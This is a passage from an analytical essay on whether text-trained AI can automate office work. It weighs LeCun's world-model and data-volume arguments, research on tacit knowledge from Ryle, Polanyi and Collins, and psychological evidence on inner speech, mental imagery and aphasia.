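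The results so far are modest. LeCun says that V-JEPA models, the video versions of JEPA, can detect when something physically impossible happens in a video. But Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that new papers from his circle supported the aim of JEPA while showing that current models were brittle. LeCun himself told the Brown audience that, at best, people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level AI.

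Gamble argues that most of the economy runs on physical systems and that text is only a wrapper around the work. This is an argument against the share claim. Even if AMI built a perfect controller for jet engines, that would not show whether text and images are enough to do an accountant's work.

### Othello and the fridge in the apple

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown, argued in The Gradient in 2025 that if language captures too little of human cognition, adding images, sound and video won't solve the problem.

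One of Spiegel's reasons concerns how engineers combine modalities. They encode pictures and words into the same space of numbers, then use a separate decoder for each modality to restore the details. Spiegel objects that this leaves part of the meaning in the decoders, which may be inconsistent with each other. NAVER's speech decoder, which needs its own sample of the voice, is a fair example.

Spiegel's other reason is that training on more modalities is no substitute for interaction. People formed their concepts over hundreds of thousands of years by interacting with the world and each other, but the training data contains only the resulting concepts. A model can learn all of these without learning how to form a new one. Adding video doesn't help much, because a video of someone untying a knot shows only the pulls that person chose to make. Spiegel would prefer a single perception system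 for text, images and video, and a single action system for writing, moving around and handling objects.

Engineers could fix the decoders without building a robot. The point about interaction is stronger, but it applies less to models trained with reinforcement learning. A model that writes a program and tries another approach when a test fails is interacting with a digital environment, which may be the only kind a programmer's job requires.

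Spiegel also disputes a well-known piece of evidence that prediction can teach a model about the world the text describes. Researchers trained a network on lists of legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. The network was never shown a board, yet the researchers could work out the state of the board from the numbers inside the network. The network seemed to have built a model of the game from the moves alone.

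Spiegel replies that a list of Othello moves determines where every disc is, but no description of a kitchen determines where everything in it is. He adds that you can play a game of Othello with pen and paper, but you can't sweep a floor that way.

Spiegel seems to be right about the kitchen, and his example suggests asking of any job how far its documents settle the facts they describe. A company's share register settles them almost entirely. The drawings of an unbuilt bridge come fairly close, because there is no existing bridge that they could misdescribe. But an inspector's report on an old bridge leaves out nearly everything about it. So some office work is a lot like Othello in this respect, and Spiegel's objection applies mostly to other kinds of work.

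The Othello network also used some rules that don't hold in every game. One was that if nobody has played on square B4 before someone plays on A4, then B4 is empty, which is wrong whenever a player takes B4 later. Spiegel suspects that language models are full of such shortcuts, because a model trained on prediction will learn the easiest rules that still predict well. LeCun similarly worries that a model that seemed brilliant will get something basic wrong when a question falls outside its training. For automation, this is more troubling than the point about floors, because a shortcut that works in 99 insurance claims out of 100 may fail on the one that ends up in court.

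Spiegel goes further and guesses that language models have turned questions of meaning into questions of grammar. People reject the sentence "The fridge is in the apple" because they know how big fridges are. A system that had never seen a fridge could learn a rule of grammar that allows "The apple is in the fridge" but not the reverse. With enough text, it could learn a separate rule for every such case.

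But this would be a very inefficient way to predict words. A vocabulary of 10,000 objects has about 100 million ordered pairs, and each pair would need its own rule. Giving each object a rough size takes only 10,000 numbers and covers every pair. If models learn whatever is easiest, as Spiegel says, they should learn the sizes. So the tendency to learn shortcuts sometimes pushes models towards learning facts about the world, though learning sizes still isn't perception and doesn't show that models have learned anything as subtle as how a wet floor feels underfoot.

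Spiegel sets a high standard for general intelligence. It has to include being able to repair a car and prepare food, so a system without hands fails however well it thinks. He also doubts that his alternative is commercially viable as long as scaling up and fine-tuning narrower models solves commercial problems, which is a large concession if the main interest is automating paid work.

### How many bytes a four-year-old has seen

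LeCun also supports his view with a calculation. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, and each carries about 1 byte per second, so the total is

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}.$$

LeCun assumes that a language model is trained on 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, or $0.9 \times 10^{14}$ bytes, and concludes that the child has seen more data than the model.

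The child's lead was much larger in the 2024 version, a factor of about 50, because LeCun allowed 10 bytes per second for each fibre and gave the model 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes. By his 2025 slides, he had cut the rate per fibre to 1 byte per second and tripled the number of tokens. A further small change, using Liu's figure of 4.5 characters per English token, reverses the result. LeCun's 30 trillion tokens would then come to about $1.35 \times 10^{14}$ bytes, slightly more than the child's total. Training sets may also keep growing, while the amount of data a child receives by age four will stay the same.

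By this count, the child and the model have taken in about the same amount of data, so the number of bytes can't explain why the child understands the physical world better. LeCun's case now depends on the kind of data. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that, at a conference in July 2026, he put the two amounts at about the same and argued that video is repetitive but dense with information about how the world works.

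The number of bytes also depends on where you count them. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the senses gather about $10^9$ bits per second, while human behaviour carries about 10. According to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, the larger number comes from the 6 million cones in an eye, the cells that detect colour, each of which puts out about 270 bits per second. Zheng and Meister got the smaller number by averaging over activities such as typing, reading, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube.

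Speech is somewhat faster. Coupé and colleagues measured 17 languages in 2019 and found that they all convey about 39 bits per second. Languages with more information in each syllable are spoken more slowly, as CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains. Here is what each rate adds up to over the same 16,000 hours:

| Where the counting happens | Rate | Total by age four |
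|---|---|---|
| Cones of both eyes | 400 MB per second | $2.3 \times 10^{16}$ bytes |
| Optic nerves (LeCun) | 2 MB per second | $1.15 \times 10^{14}$ bytes |
| Speech, if somebody talked the whole time | 39 bits per second | 280 MB |
| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 bits per second | 72 MB |

The eye discards more than 99% of the data it takes in before anything reaches the optic nerve. Everything the child did in four years would fit into 72 megabytes, or about 24 copies of *War and Peace*. LeCun's total for the child's visual input is 1.6 million times as large.

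As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the 10 bits include only information that changes the outcome of a task. A typist changes the text by pressing a different key, but not by pressing the same key slightly harder, so the extra force isn't counted. Zheng and Meister's figure therefore measures how fast people make choices that matter to the task. It gives very little information about how much they had to learn to choose well, so we can't conclude from it that the child learned only 72 megabytes.

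The low figure supports the interface claim. If a person at a desk produces about 10 bits per second, text can easily carry all of it. But this depends on the task, because how hard a pianist presses a key or an inspector taps concrete affects the outcome.

### Why bytes are not knowledge

The usual objection to LeCun's count is that most of what the eyes see is redundant, meaning that you could predict it from the rest. One frame looks almost exactly like the one before it. Rothschild's very poor video call uses about 83 kilobytes per second after compression, and 16,000 hours of that would take up less than 5 terabytes, compared with LeCun's 115. (Text compresses too, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to the child.)

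LeCun has an answer to this. In a post that Le (2025) summarises in *Model Distillation*, he says that redundancy is "precisely what you need" for learning by prediction. He has a point, because if no part of the data told you anything about any other part, there would be nothing to learn. Write $X$ for what a system has seen so far and $Y$ for what comes next. The amount that $X$ tells you about $Y$ is

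$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y)$ is how uncertain you were about $Y$ to begin with and $H(Y \mid X)$ is how uncertain you still are after seeing $X$.

Three videos can have equally large raw files but differ in how much you can learn from them. Suppose the first is pure static. Nothing in it helps you predict the next frame, so the two terms are equal and the difference is zero. The second shows a blank wall. You were never uncertain about the next frame, so both terms are zero. Only the third, which shows children playing with a ball, has a difference above zero, so it is the only one you can learn from. Byte counts therefore can't show whether LeCun or his critics are right about redundancy.

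Even the formula doesn't measure useful knowledge, because it also counts predictions of the wallpaper behind the children, which is an irrelevant detail like the leaves in the bicycle video.

The amount of data is a poor measure of the knowledge in it, as an example from one of LeCun's own slides shows. According to the slide, an Airbus A380 has 25,000 sensors, which take readings thousands of times per second. At 5,000 readings per second and one byte per reading, the aircraft would produce as many bytes as LeCun's whole text training set in a little over eight days of flying, but those bytes would contain far less knowledge than the text. V-JEPA 2 is an even better example. It trained on a million hours of video, about 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, but it doesn't understand the world 60 times as well. LeCun could reply that its video was coarser than human vision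 and that it couldn't interact with what it saw. Both replies may be right, but they again explain the difference by something other than the amount of data.

Comparing word counts makes a better case for LeCun. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would have heard about 105 million words by the age of four, and calls this estimate ludicrously high. LeCun's training set contains about 20 trillion words, roughly 190,000 times as many. Perception is an obvious candidate for what makes up the difference, but so are a better method of learning and whatever evolution built into the brain.

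People born blind help to narrow this down. Their total on LeCun's count is zero, because it includes only the optic nerves, yet they learn to talk, reason and hold jobs. So the $10^{14}$ bytes can't be necessary for any of those things. (How much blind people know about colour and appearance is a separate question, which experiments have tested directly.)

Blind people do have other senses. A forum post, *Data and "tokens" a 30 year old human "trains" on*, estimates that hearing takes in about 0.18 megabytes per second and touch about 5. The figure for touch is probably much too high, because it counts receptors in the skin rather than what the nerves transmit. Hearing alone would come to about $10^{13}$ bytes by age four, around a ninth of LeCun's figure for text. Blind children also reach for things, drop them and ask people about them. LeCun, Browning and Spiegel could all say that these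 other senses and actions are what matter. The example of blind people can't refute them, because nobody has ever grown up with text as their only contact with the world.

### What would count against each side

LeCun's favourite evidence is that a ten-year-old can clear a table, a teenager can learn to drive in 20 hours, and a house cat can plan complicated movements, while machines are far behind. None of these is cognitive work, so they are weaker evidence about office jobs than they seem. Evidence that the same poor grasp of the physical world causes mistakes in office work would matter much more. For example, a model might approve drawings for a part that no worker could reach to install, and keep doing so however many drawings it had studied.

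The clearest evidence against LeCun would be a language model that could reliably predict from an unfamiliar factory's sensor data what would happen if someone closed a valve that nobody had closed before. He has said that language models are "completely useless" with such signals. If they ran robots well, that would also count against him. Success at another kind of mathematics wouldn't, because he already accepts that they can do mathematics.

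A controlled comparison could provide evidence against either side. Developers could train two models with the same text and computing power, then give one extra training in acting in a physical or simulated world and the other more text. They could then test both on desk work, such as reviewing building plans or diagnosing faults from written reports. If the first model did much better, text would be missing something that desk work needs. If they did equally well, the perception argument would be mostly irrelevant to office jobs, even if it remained true of robots.

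LeCun told Gamble that language will end up as "an interface to a system that thinks", a prediction his own company could test. If he is right, a model that had already learned about the world from video and action should need very little text to talk about it well. A child's 105 million words would be a natural limit. If a JEPA system learned to do office work from that much text, it would be very strong evidence that perception had supplied the rest. If it needed trillions of words, as other companies' models do, then most of what office work requires was probably in the text.

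## The case from knowledge that is never written down

LeCun's argument is strongest for physical work, but a different argument also applies to desk jobs. Skilled people in every line of work rely on tacit knowledge, which they use but have not stated and perhaps cannot state. If a machine has only what people recorded, it will miss this knowledge, and the record claim fails.

People who make this argument often confuse two problems. Experts may be unable to state what they know as rules, or nobody may have recorded what they know, even if the experts could easily have explained it. Machine learning has largely got around the first problem, but it does much less about the second.

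### Ryle's chess player

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) attacked a view common among his fellow philosophers, that acting intelligently means consulting some truths and then following them. He imagined a good chess player who tells a bad one every rule, tactic and maxim he can think of. The bad player memorises them all but may still play badly, because he also has to notice which maxim fits the position and work out how to apply it.

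Giving someone more rules about when to use the ones they already have doesn't help, because they have to apply the new rules too. If every intelligent act required someone to first consider a rule intelligently, considering that rule would require first considering another, and nobody could ever start. Ryle compared this to a world where nobody could get a loan because nobody had any money to lend.

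The same thing can happen in pure reasoning. Ryle, using a puzzle from Lewis Carroll, describes a pupil who understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this as another premise and still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. So even a lawyer or an accountant, whose work is nearly all reasoning from documents, needs an ability that no further document can supply.

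This is a serious problem for the expert systems of the 1980s, which programmers built by interviewing experts and typing in their rules. It is much less of a problem for a neural network, because training changes how the network responds instead of adding truths to a list that it has to consult. Training is therefore more like practising chess than memorising maxims.

*Knowing How*, a 2001 article by Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, replied to Ryle. Shieber, in a defence of Ryle, describes them as denying a fundamental distinction and treating knowing how as a form of knowing that. Snowdon had presented a paper on the same side in 1994. On Stanley and Williamson's account, you know how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that you know is a way for you to ride. They think the regress never starts, because people can use a fact without stopping to consider it, as when you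 turn a knob knowing that this opens the door.

Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, people may not be able to write down all their know-how as facts. On their view, a person with know-how must also know the fact in a practical way. Someone who has never cycled can watch a cyclist and truthfully say "that is a way to ride", but will still fall off. The fact may also be one that people can state only by pointing and saying "like that", so this view gives the record claim very little support.

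### More than we can tell

The slogan for this line of thought, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. His point was partly that people can be wrong about how their own skills work. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that someone may happily ride a bicycle with an entirely mistaken idea of how he keeps his balance.

Faces are his best example. Any description of a friend probably fits millions of other people, yet you can pick the friend out at a glance. The British police had a file of 550 facial features that witnesses could combine into a likeness, but the result was still only one clue among others. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated. He recognised the man only after seeing a film of him walking.

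Polanyi thought we cannot put some of our knowledge into words because we rely on small cues while attending to something else. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. In one experiment Polanyi cites, psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects began to anticipate the shocks, but they named the wrong syllables when asked which ones came before the shocks. Experts interviewed about the rules they follow might give similarly unreliable answers.

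He extended the point to professional work. Medical students can learn lists of symptoms from a textbook, but they have to learn to use those lists at the bedside. A teacher's instructions always leave out something that the pupil has to work out for himself.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned this into an argument about computers. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, claimed that people follow rules when they start learning a skill and stop using them as they become expert. A learner driver might change gear at a speed set by an instructor, while an experienced driver no longer uses a rule. To test this, they had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, though he can't have had much attention left for reasoning about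 the position. The brothers concluded that a program built from an expert's rules would never be more than competent.

A similar argument is that typists slow down when they consciously follow the rules they learned with. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes the sociologist Harry Collins's reply that this has to do with "the way humans work" and not with the task, since a machine could follow typing rules at any speed. Chess supports Collins, because Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through millions of positions a second, which no master does. Dreyfus seems to have been right about how experts think, and that interviewing them was a poor way to build a machine. He was wrong to the extent that he took these as limits on every other way of building one.

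### Why examples can replace rules but not records

The economist David Autor named the problem "Polanyi's paradox" in a 2014 paper on employment. For most of the history of computing, programmers could automate a task only by spelling out every step, so they could not automate tasks that people did without being able to explain how. This helps explain why computers took over much bookkeeping and routine clerical work but left management and cleaning to people. Autor saw machine learning as a possible way around the paradox, though he doubted how far it would go.

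Machine learning can capture much of the knowledge that people can't put into words. Polanyi was right that nobody can state the rule for matching a face to a name, so nobody can write that rule into a program. But a face recogniser can be trained on a large number of photographs labelled with the right names, and the people who supply the names don't have to know how they recognise anyone. The same goes for a radiologist's diagnoses or an editor's corrections, provided that the files contain both what the expert saw and what the expert decided.

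That condition often fails. Let $X$ be everything on file about a case, $Z$ be what the expert knew but nobody recorded, and $Y$ be the expert's decision. Then

$$H(Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X, Z) + I(Y; Z \mid X).$$

The left side is how uncertain a perfect learner would be about the decision if it had only the files. The first term on the right is how uncertain it would be if it also had the unrecorded knowledge. The last term is the extra uncertainty from not having that knowledge, and training on more files of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

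Suppose a loan officer reads each application form and then calls the applicant's last employer, but keeps no record of the call. She approves 70% of applicants with a certain kind of form, and decides which ones based on the call. A model trained on her files can learn this rate, but not which of these applicants she will approve. If it approves them all, it will match her decisions 70% of the time, and training on more files won't improve this. In the Direct Approach, this uncertainty would be part of $H(p)$, the loss that no model can remove. A model could therefore imitate her files perfectly without any information about what the employers said.

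However, the bank's aim is to know who will repay, not to copy the loan officer. If its files include repayments, a model might find patterns in the forms that she never noticed. Those patterns could make up for the missing calls, or more than make up for them. The remaining difficulty is that nobody knows whether the applicants she refused would have repaid.

Brookings' *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)* tries to estimate how much unrecorded knowledge matters. It draws on a review of 102 randomised trials of programmes to help people find work, such as vocational training and wage subsidies. For the training programmes, recorded factors such as their length and the state of the economy explained about 30% of the variation in results. The commentary suggests that experienced practitioners' skill may account for some of the rest. But the unexplained 70% also includes measurement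 error, chance, and facts that would be easy to record, so it doesn't measure how much unrecorded knowledge matters.

According to the same commentary, an AI can use tacit knowledge only after someone has put it into words. This is the old version of Polanyi's paradox. Face recognition is a counterexample, because a machine can learn it from recorded examples without a verbal description.

Some knowledge is easy to put into words but doesn't stay true for long. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues against central economic planning, using examples such as the shipper who finds cargo for half-empty steamers and the estate agent who knows about temporary opportunities. Hayek thought no planning office could use what these people know, because it would have to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality. He wanted to leave decisions that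 depend on this knowledge to the "man on the spot".

It is easy to put into words that a steamer is half empty, but the ship will have left by the time a report of it gets into a training set. A machine doing the shipper's job would need today's messages while it worked, and somebody can supply them if they exist. Hayek's complaint about statistics is also weaker against a machine that can read all the original emails. His argument is strongest where there is no message to read, because the news travelled by telephone or because the shipper makes a living by keeping it to himself.

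### Seven laboratories and a laser

The best-known case study of knowledge missing from the written record is about the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built one of the simpler versions could build another in a few days.

For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at all seven British laboratories he found that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He later visited the North American laboratories that their knowledge had come from. Nobody he spoke to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and there was already a considerable literature. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a group with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Scientists told Collins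 of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the device, both of which failed.

Secrecy is part of the explanation. The laboratories were competing, and one scientist admitted to telling visitors the truth but not the whole truth. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article always proves you have done the work but never enables anyone else to repeat it.

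In other cases, the people with working lasers didn't realise what the others needed to be told. One group supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. A laboratory that tried to do this found it impossible. Collins thought better cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory had made working electrodes by filing them roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had successfully used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

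And some of what mattered was unknown to everyone. Early builders gave their lasers a short top lead because the design they were copying had one, without knowing that the length affected whether the laser worked. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this can't be tacit knowledge, since nobody knew it. For a machine the label hardly matters, but the example does favour including images in the record. A photograph would have shown the short lead, whereas a written description would probably have left it out. (Copying wasn't always enough. One British group built what it believed to be an exact replica, couldn't get it to work and gave up.)

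The study is weaker evidence about documents in general than people sometimes assume. Collins himself said that a new, experimental field suited his argument unusually well, and that the early papers were little more than claims to have got there first. A later article was far more detailed, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. But an American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances, and changed its plans as a result.

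In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) describes a similar delay. Russian physicists had measured how little energy vibrating sapphire loses, and Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat the measurements. He attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. It is hard to say how much, because distrust of the Russian results could also have kept people from trying.

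### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins later decided that his early work had confused three things. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls them relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but haven't, because they are keeping it secret or don't realize that someone else needs it. The banister rail is an example, and Collins thinks that much of what the laser builders lacked was of this kind. Offices have a lot of it, such as the fact that one client's figures always need checking twice. A machine can have this knowledge as soon as somebody writes it down or gives it in answer to the machine's question. It might also rediscover some of it by trial and error where trials are easy to run.

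Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body, and balancing on a bicycle is the standard case. Polanyi worked out that a rider who is leaning at an angle $\alpha$ while travelling at speed $v$ has to steer into a curve whose radius $r$ satisfies

$$r \propto \frac{v^2}{\alpha}.$$

No human can use this formula while riding, but Collins points out that a robot with faster reactions might. Somatic knowledge is therefore a problem for engineers who build robots, but it matters little for desk work, because a program that produces text doesn't have to learn to type.

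Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals acquire it by taking part. Collins's main example is language, which its speakers change collectively. Another is the work of a master baker. Machines can do much of it, but how far a loaf may depart from the ideal depends on what people accept. Riding a bicycle in traffic also requires collective knowledge, because unspoken road conventions vary from place to place. Collins called these conventions "unknowable to any entity but humans" in a passage reprinted in Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*.

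Collins considers relational knowledge the easiest of these to make explicit and collective knowledge the hardest. He saw no way to explain collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee", though he allowed that a genius might find one tomorrow. For a machine that learns from examples, the order may be nearly reversed. Nobody can write out all the rules of English usage, but every English sentence contains evidence of them, and a training set contains trillions of words. Anyone at the American laboratory could have written "banister rail works", but until someone did, a machine had no text to learn it from. Collins has always compared building the laser to learning a new language. That comparison made the task sound impossible for a machine in 1974, but it makes the task sound fairly promising now that machines can learn languages from text.

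Collins has partly changed his own position. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he accepts that neural networks have made startling progress with language and could keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet. He objects that they have no moral compass and make things up as fluently as they report facts.

*Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026) is more sceptical. It describes "overshadowing", in which a model has seen so much discussion of a familiar problem that it gives the usual answer even after a small change has made that answer nonsense. The paper used a new version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game-show contestant choosing among three doors, and found that models and people responded very differently. It concludes that the intelligence is in the humans. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with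 models proving conjectures that no human had proved, since they had no settled answer to repeat. But overshadowing could still be a nuisance in office work. A model might treat a contract as standard when one clause is different, and lawyers are paid to catch such differences.

Language is also the collective knowledge that text is most likely to capture, because hundreds of millions of people write English. A firm with 30 employees has conventions too, such as how blunt a report to a client may be or which deadlines must be met. Most of the people who know them have never had a reason to write them down, so a small group's collective knowledge can be as absent from its files as a trade secret.

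### Fluency without practice

Collins also provides the most useful evidence in this tradition for the record claim. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) recounts that, while studying physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, he realised he could take part competently in their technical conversations, although he couldn't run their equipment or do their mathematics. He called this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a field gained by talking with its practitioners, without practising it.

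In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) tested the idea with an imitation game, a Turing test with a person in place of the computer. A judge who has some ability questions two people, one who has it and one who is pretending, and tries to tell from their answers which is which. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colour, and judges couldn't pick them out when they pretended to have normal colour vision. People without perfect pitch have rarely heard anyone discuss it, and judges could tell when they were pretending to have it. Success at pretending depended on exposure to how people talk about an ability rather than on having it.

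Collins then tried the game on the physicists. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* describes how a real expert questions a group that includes Collins. In the best-known version, nine gravitational-wave researchers compared his written answers with those of a genuine physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two chose Collins as the physicist.

Many office jobs consist of judging and discussing what other people do. Collins and colleagues describe interactional expertise as the medium of peer review, review committees, interdisciplinary projects and specialist journalism. If a person can learn to do this work through language alone, a machine might too, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to automate office work.

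However, the language Collins learned from was mostly conversation. His contact with the field began in 1972, when physicists were arguing over whether Joe Weber had detected gravitational waves. He went from laboratory to laboratory, where he could ask questions and hear what people thought of each other's results. Journals don't show this well, because a paper that nobody believes looks much like one that everybody believes. He said in Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You* that immersion in the specialists' discourse is the only way to keep up with a field's cutting edge. A model trained on the journals gets only the part of that discourse that physicists published, unless somebody has also recorded the conversations.

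## Whether people think in words and pictures, and whether it matters

The thought claim says that people think in words and mental pictures. The evidence is mostly against it, at least for words, though many people find it obvious because they seem to hear themselves think. Collins needed years of conversation to pick up what physicists knew. If the claim is right, most of that knowledge was at least in a form that somebody could have written down or drawn.

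### Two codes and an invented island

The Canadian psychologist Allan Paivio gave the idea its best-known scientific form in the early 1970s. His dual coding theory holds that the mind has two connected systems, one for words and one for images, and that people can store the same thing in both. You can remember "hammer" as a word and as a picture of a hammer, while "justice" has to get by mostly as a word. Suppose each code alone gives you a 40% chance of recalling an item, and the two work independently. Your chance of recalling it from at least one of them is then

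$$1 - (1 - 0.4)(1 - 0.4) = 0.64.$$

People remember concrete words better than abstract ones, and pictures better than words. But concrete words may have this advantage because they bring a situation to mind more easily, and it can shrink when an experimenter supplies a context for the abstract ones. Remembering a list is also different from reasoning about a contract. Paivio counted sounds and the feel of things as part of his image system, so even he wasn't claiming that people think only in words and pictures.

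Psychologists also argued for decades about whether mental images are like pictures. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of block figures and asked whether the two were the same figure. People took about a second longer to answer for every 60 degrees of rotation between the two figures, as if they were turning one of them in their heads. Stephen Kosslyn later had people memorise a map of an invented island. When they imagined moving from one landmark to another, longer distances took more time, and Kosslyn concluded that a mental image preserves distances the way a picture does.

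Zenon Pylyshyn thought people were storing something more like a list of facts. He argued that people know it takes longer to look across a greater distance, so they reproduce the delay when an experimenter asks them to imagine doing it. In his own experiments, distance no longer affected how long people took when they only had to give the compass direction from one landmark to another. Kosslyn answered with brain scans showing activity in areas that handle early vision, and found that disrupting one of those areas with magnetic pulses slowed people down on imagery tasks. But some patients with damage there can still visualise.

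The psychologist John Anderson argued in 1978 that timing experiments alone could never settle whether the mind stores information as pictures or as lists of facts. The two can be what Larkin and Simon call informationally equivalent, and a theorist can predict fast or slow responses from either one by changing the assumptions about how the mind reads it. That seems right, and it makes the dispute less important for automation, because an engineer who remembers a floor plan can draw it whichever way it was stored.

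### What people report when a beeper goes off

Asking people how they think is unreliable, because most already have a theory about it. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed a method called descriptive experience sampling to reduce the influence of these theories. A participant carries a beeper that goes off at random, jots down what they were experiencing at that moment, and discusses the notes with an interviewer within 24 hours. In 2008 Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt used the method to collect ten moments from each of 30 students.

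Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report*, took the quicker route and asked 260 other students to estimate how often they had the same kinds of experience. The two sets of figures are far apart:

| Kind of experience | Sampled moments (30 students) | Own estimates (260 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Inner speech | 26% | 68% |
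| Inner seeing | 34% | 66% |
| Unsymbolized thinking | 22% | 38% |
| Feelings | 26% | 74% |
| Sensory awareness | 22% | 62% |

(The 2019 article gives the 2008 result for inner speech as 28%. The columns add up to more than 100% because one moment can contain several of these things.)

The surprising category is unsymbolized thinking, which Hurlburt and Akhter (2008, *Unsymbolized thinking*) define as the experience of a definite thought with no words, images or other symbols. One participant, Evelyn, was watching an advertisement and wondering whether one internet provider was cheaper than another. She described the thought four or five times in slightly different words but with the same meaning. People who report inner speech usually become confident about the exact words, so Evelyn's shifting wording is some evidence that her thought had no words.

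People can be badly wrong about how they think. *What goes on in the resting-state?* describes a participant, Jane, who believed that 90 or 95% of her thinking was in words. Words appeared in 14% of her everyday samples and 25% of those taken in a brain scanner.

But the low figures depend on the interviews as well as the beeper. *Inner Speech*, a review article, mentions an early study in which students filled in a short questionnaire after each beep, and about three quarters of their samples contained an interior monologue. Hurlburt's interviews may get people to stop assuming that their thoughts were in words, or they may teach people to stop counting faint inner speech. It is hard to see how anyone could check which is happening, since only the person being interviewed can observe their own thoughts.

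Hurlburt and Akhter also say they describe experience and take no position on what underlies it. Evelyn could be thinking in words without noticing. So the beeper evidence can't refute the thought claim by itself, but it removes the main reason for believing it, which is that thinking feels like talking.

The most useful example for automation is Charlene, who was planning a statistics lecture when the beeper went off. She was deciding between real census data and made-up data that would take less time to explain. She had no words or images in mind, but her reasons fit easily into a sentence. Some thoughts that occur without words can therefore still be stated, unlike tacit knowledge that nobody can put into words. But the lecture would have shown only which data she picked, and her reasons were recorded because she happened to be carrying a beeper.

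### Managing without an inner voice or a mind's eye

If thinking required inner speech, people with little of it should be bad at thinking. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) compared 46 people who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot, drawn from 1,037 who had filled in a questionnaire about how they think. In one test, participants saw five words and typed them back in order. When the words were unrelated, the group with little inner speech put an average of 3.69 in the right place, compared with 4.19 for the other group. The first group also had more trouble judging whether the names of two pictured objects, such as a bone and a cone, rhymed.

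On two other tests, people with little inner speech did as well as others. One involved switching between adding and subtracting, and the other involved telling similar silhouettes of cats and dogs apart. Nedergaard suggested to the University of Copenhagen (2024) that they may have learned other strategies. Some said they tapped a different finger for each kind of task.

The group with little inner speech may still have had some, since its members came from roughly the bottom fifth of questionnaire scores. There is even a hint that they used the sounds of words without noticing. Words that sound alike, such as "bought", "sort" and "wart", are hard to keep in order, presumably because people rehearse them by sound. The group with little inner speech scored 0.67 of a word lower on these than on unrelated words, and the other group scored 0.76 lower, but the study was too small to conclude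 much from that comparison.

People who can't form mental pictures also manage surprisingly well. In 2010 the neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues described MX, a retired building surveyor who lost the ability to visualise after a heart procedure. MX performed normally on standard tests of visual imagery and memory. On a task like Shepard and Metzler's he got the answers right, but his times did not rise with the angle of rotation as they usually do, so he was probably using another method. Zeman later named the condition aphantasia.

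Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues (2021) asked people with and without aphantasia to draw photographs of rooms from memory. The people with aphantasia drew fewer objects and used less colour. But they placed objects as accurately as the other group and added fewer that weren't in the photographs, so their drawings might be better for some jobs.

### Reasoning after the words are gone

The strongest evidence against the claim that people think in words comes from people with severe aphasia, in which brain damage destroys much of the ability to produce and understand language. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review such cases in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. Some of these patients can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, follow instructions given without words, and work out what someone else believes. The researchers who studied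 them checked that the patients had lost words and grammar, not just hearing or control of the mouth.

Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. Researchers first scan a person reading sentences and doing a similar task without meaningful language, then compare the two scans to find the person's language network. This network shows little activity when the person does arithmetic, formal logic, or difficult memory tasks, or makes judgments about other people's minds.

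The brain's language network also shows little activity while people read computer code. Programs consist entirely of text, but programmers seem to understand them mainly with a different network, which also handles mathematics and unfamiliar problems. Programming is therefore a very clear case in which the interface claim is true and the thought claim is false.

Conversely, some people with genetic disorders or brain injuries have nearly normal language but difficulty reasoning, so fluent speech doesn't guarantee good thinking.

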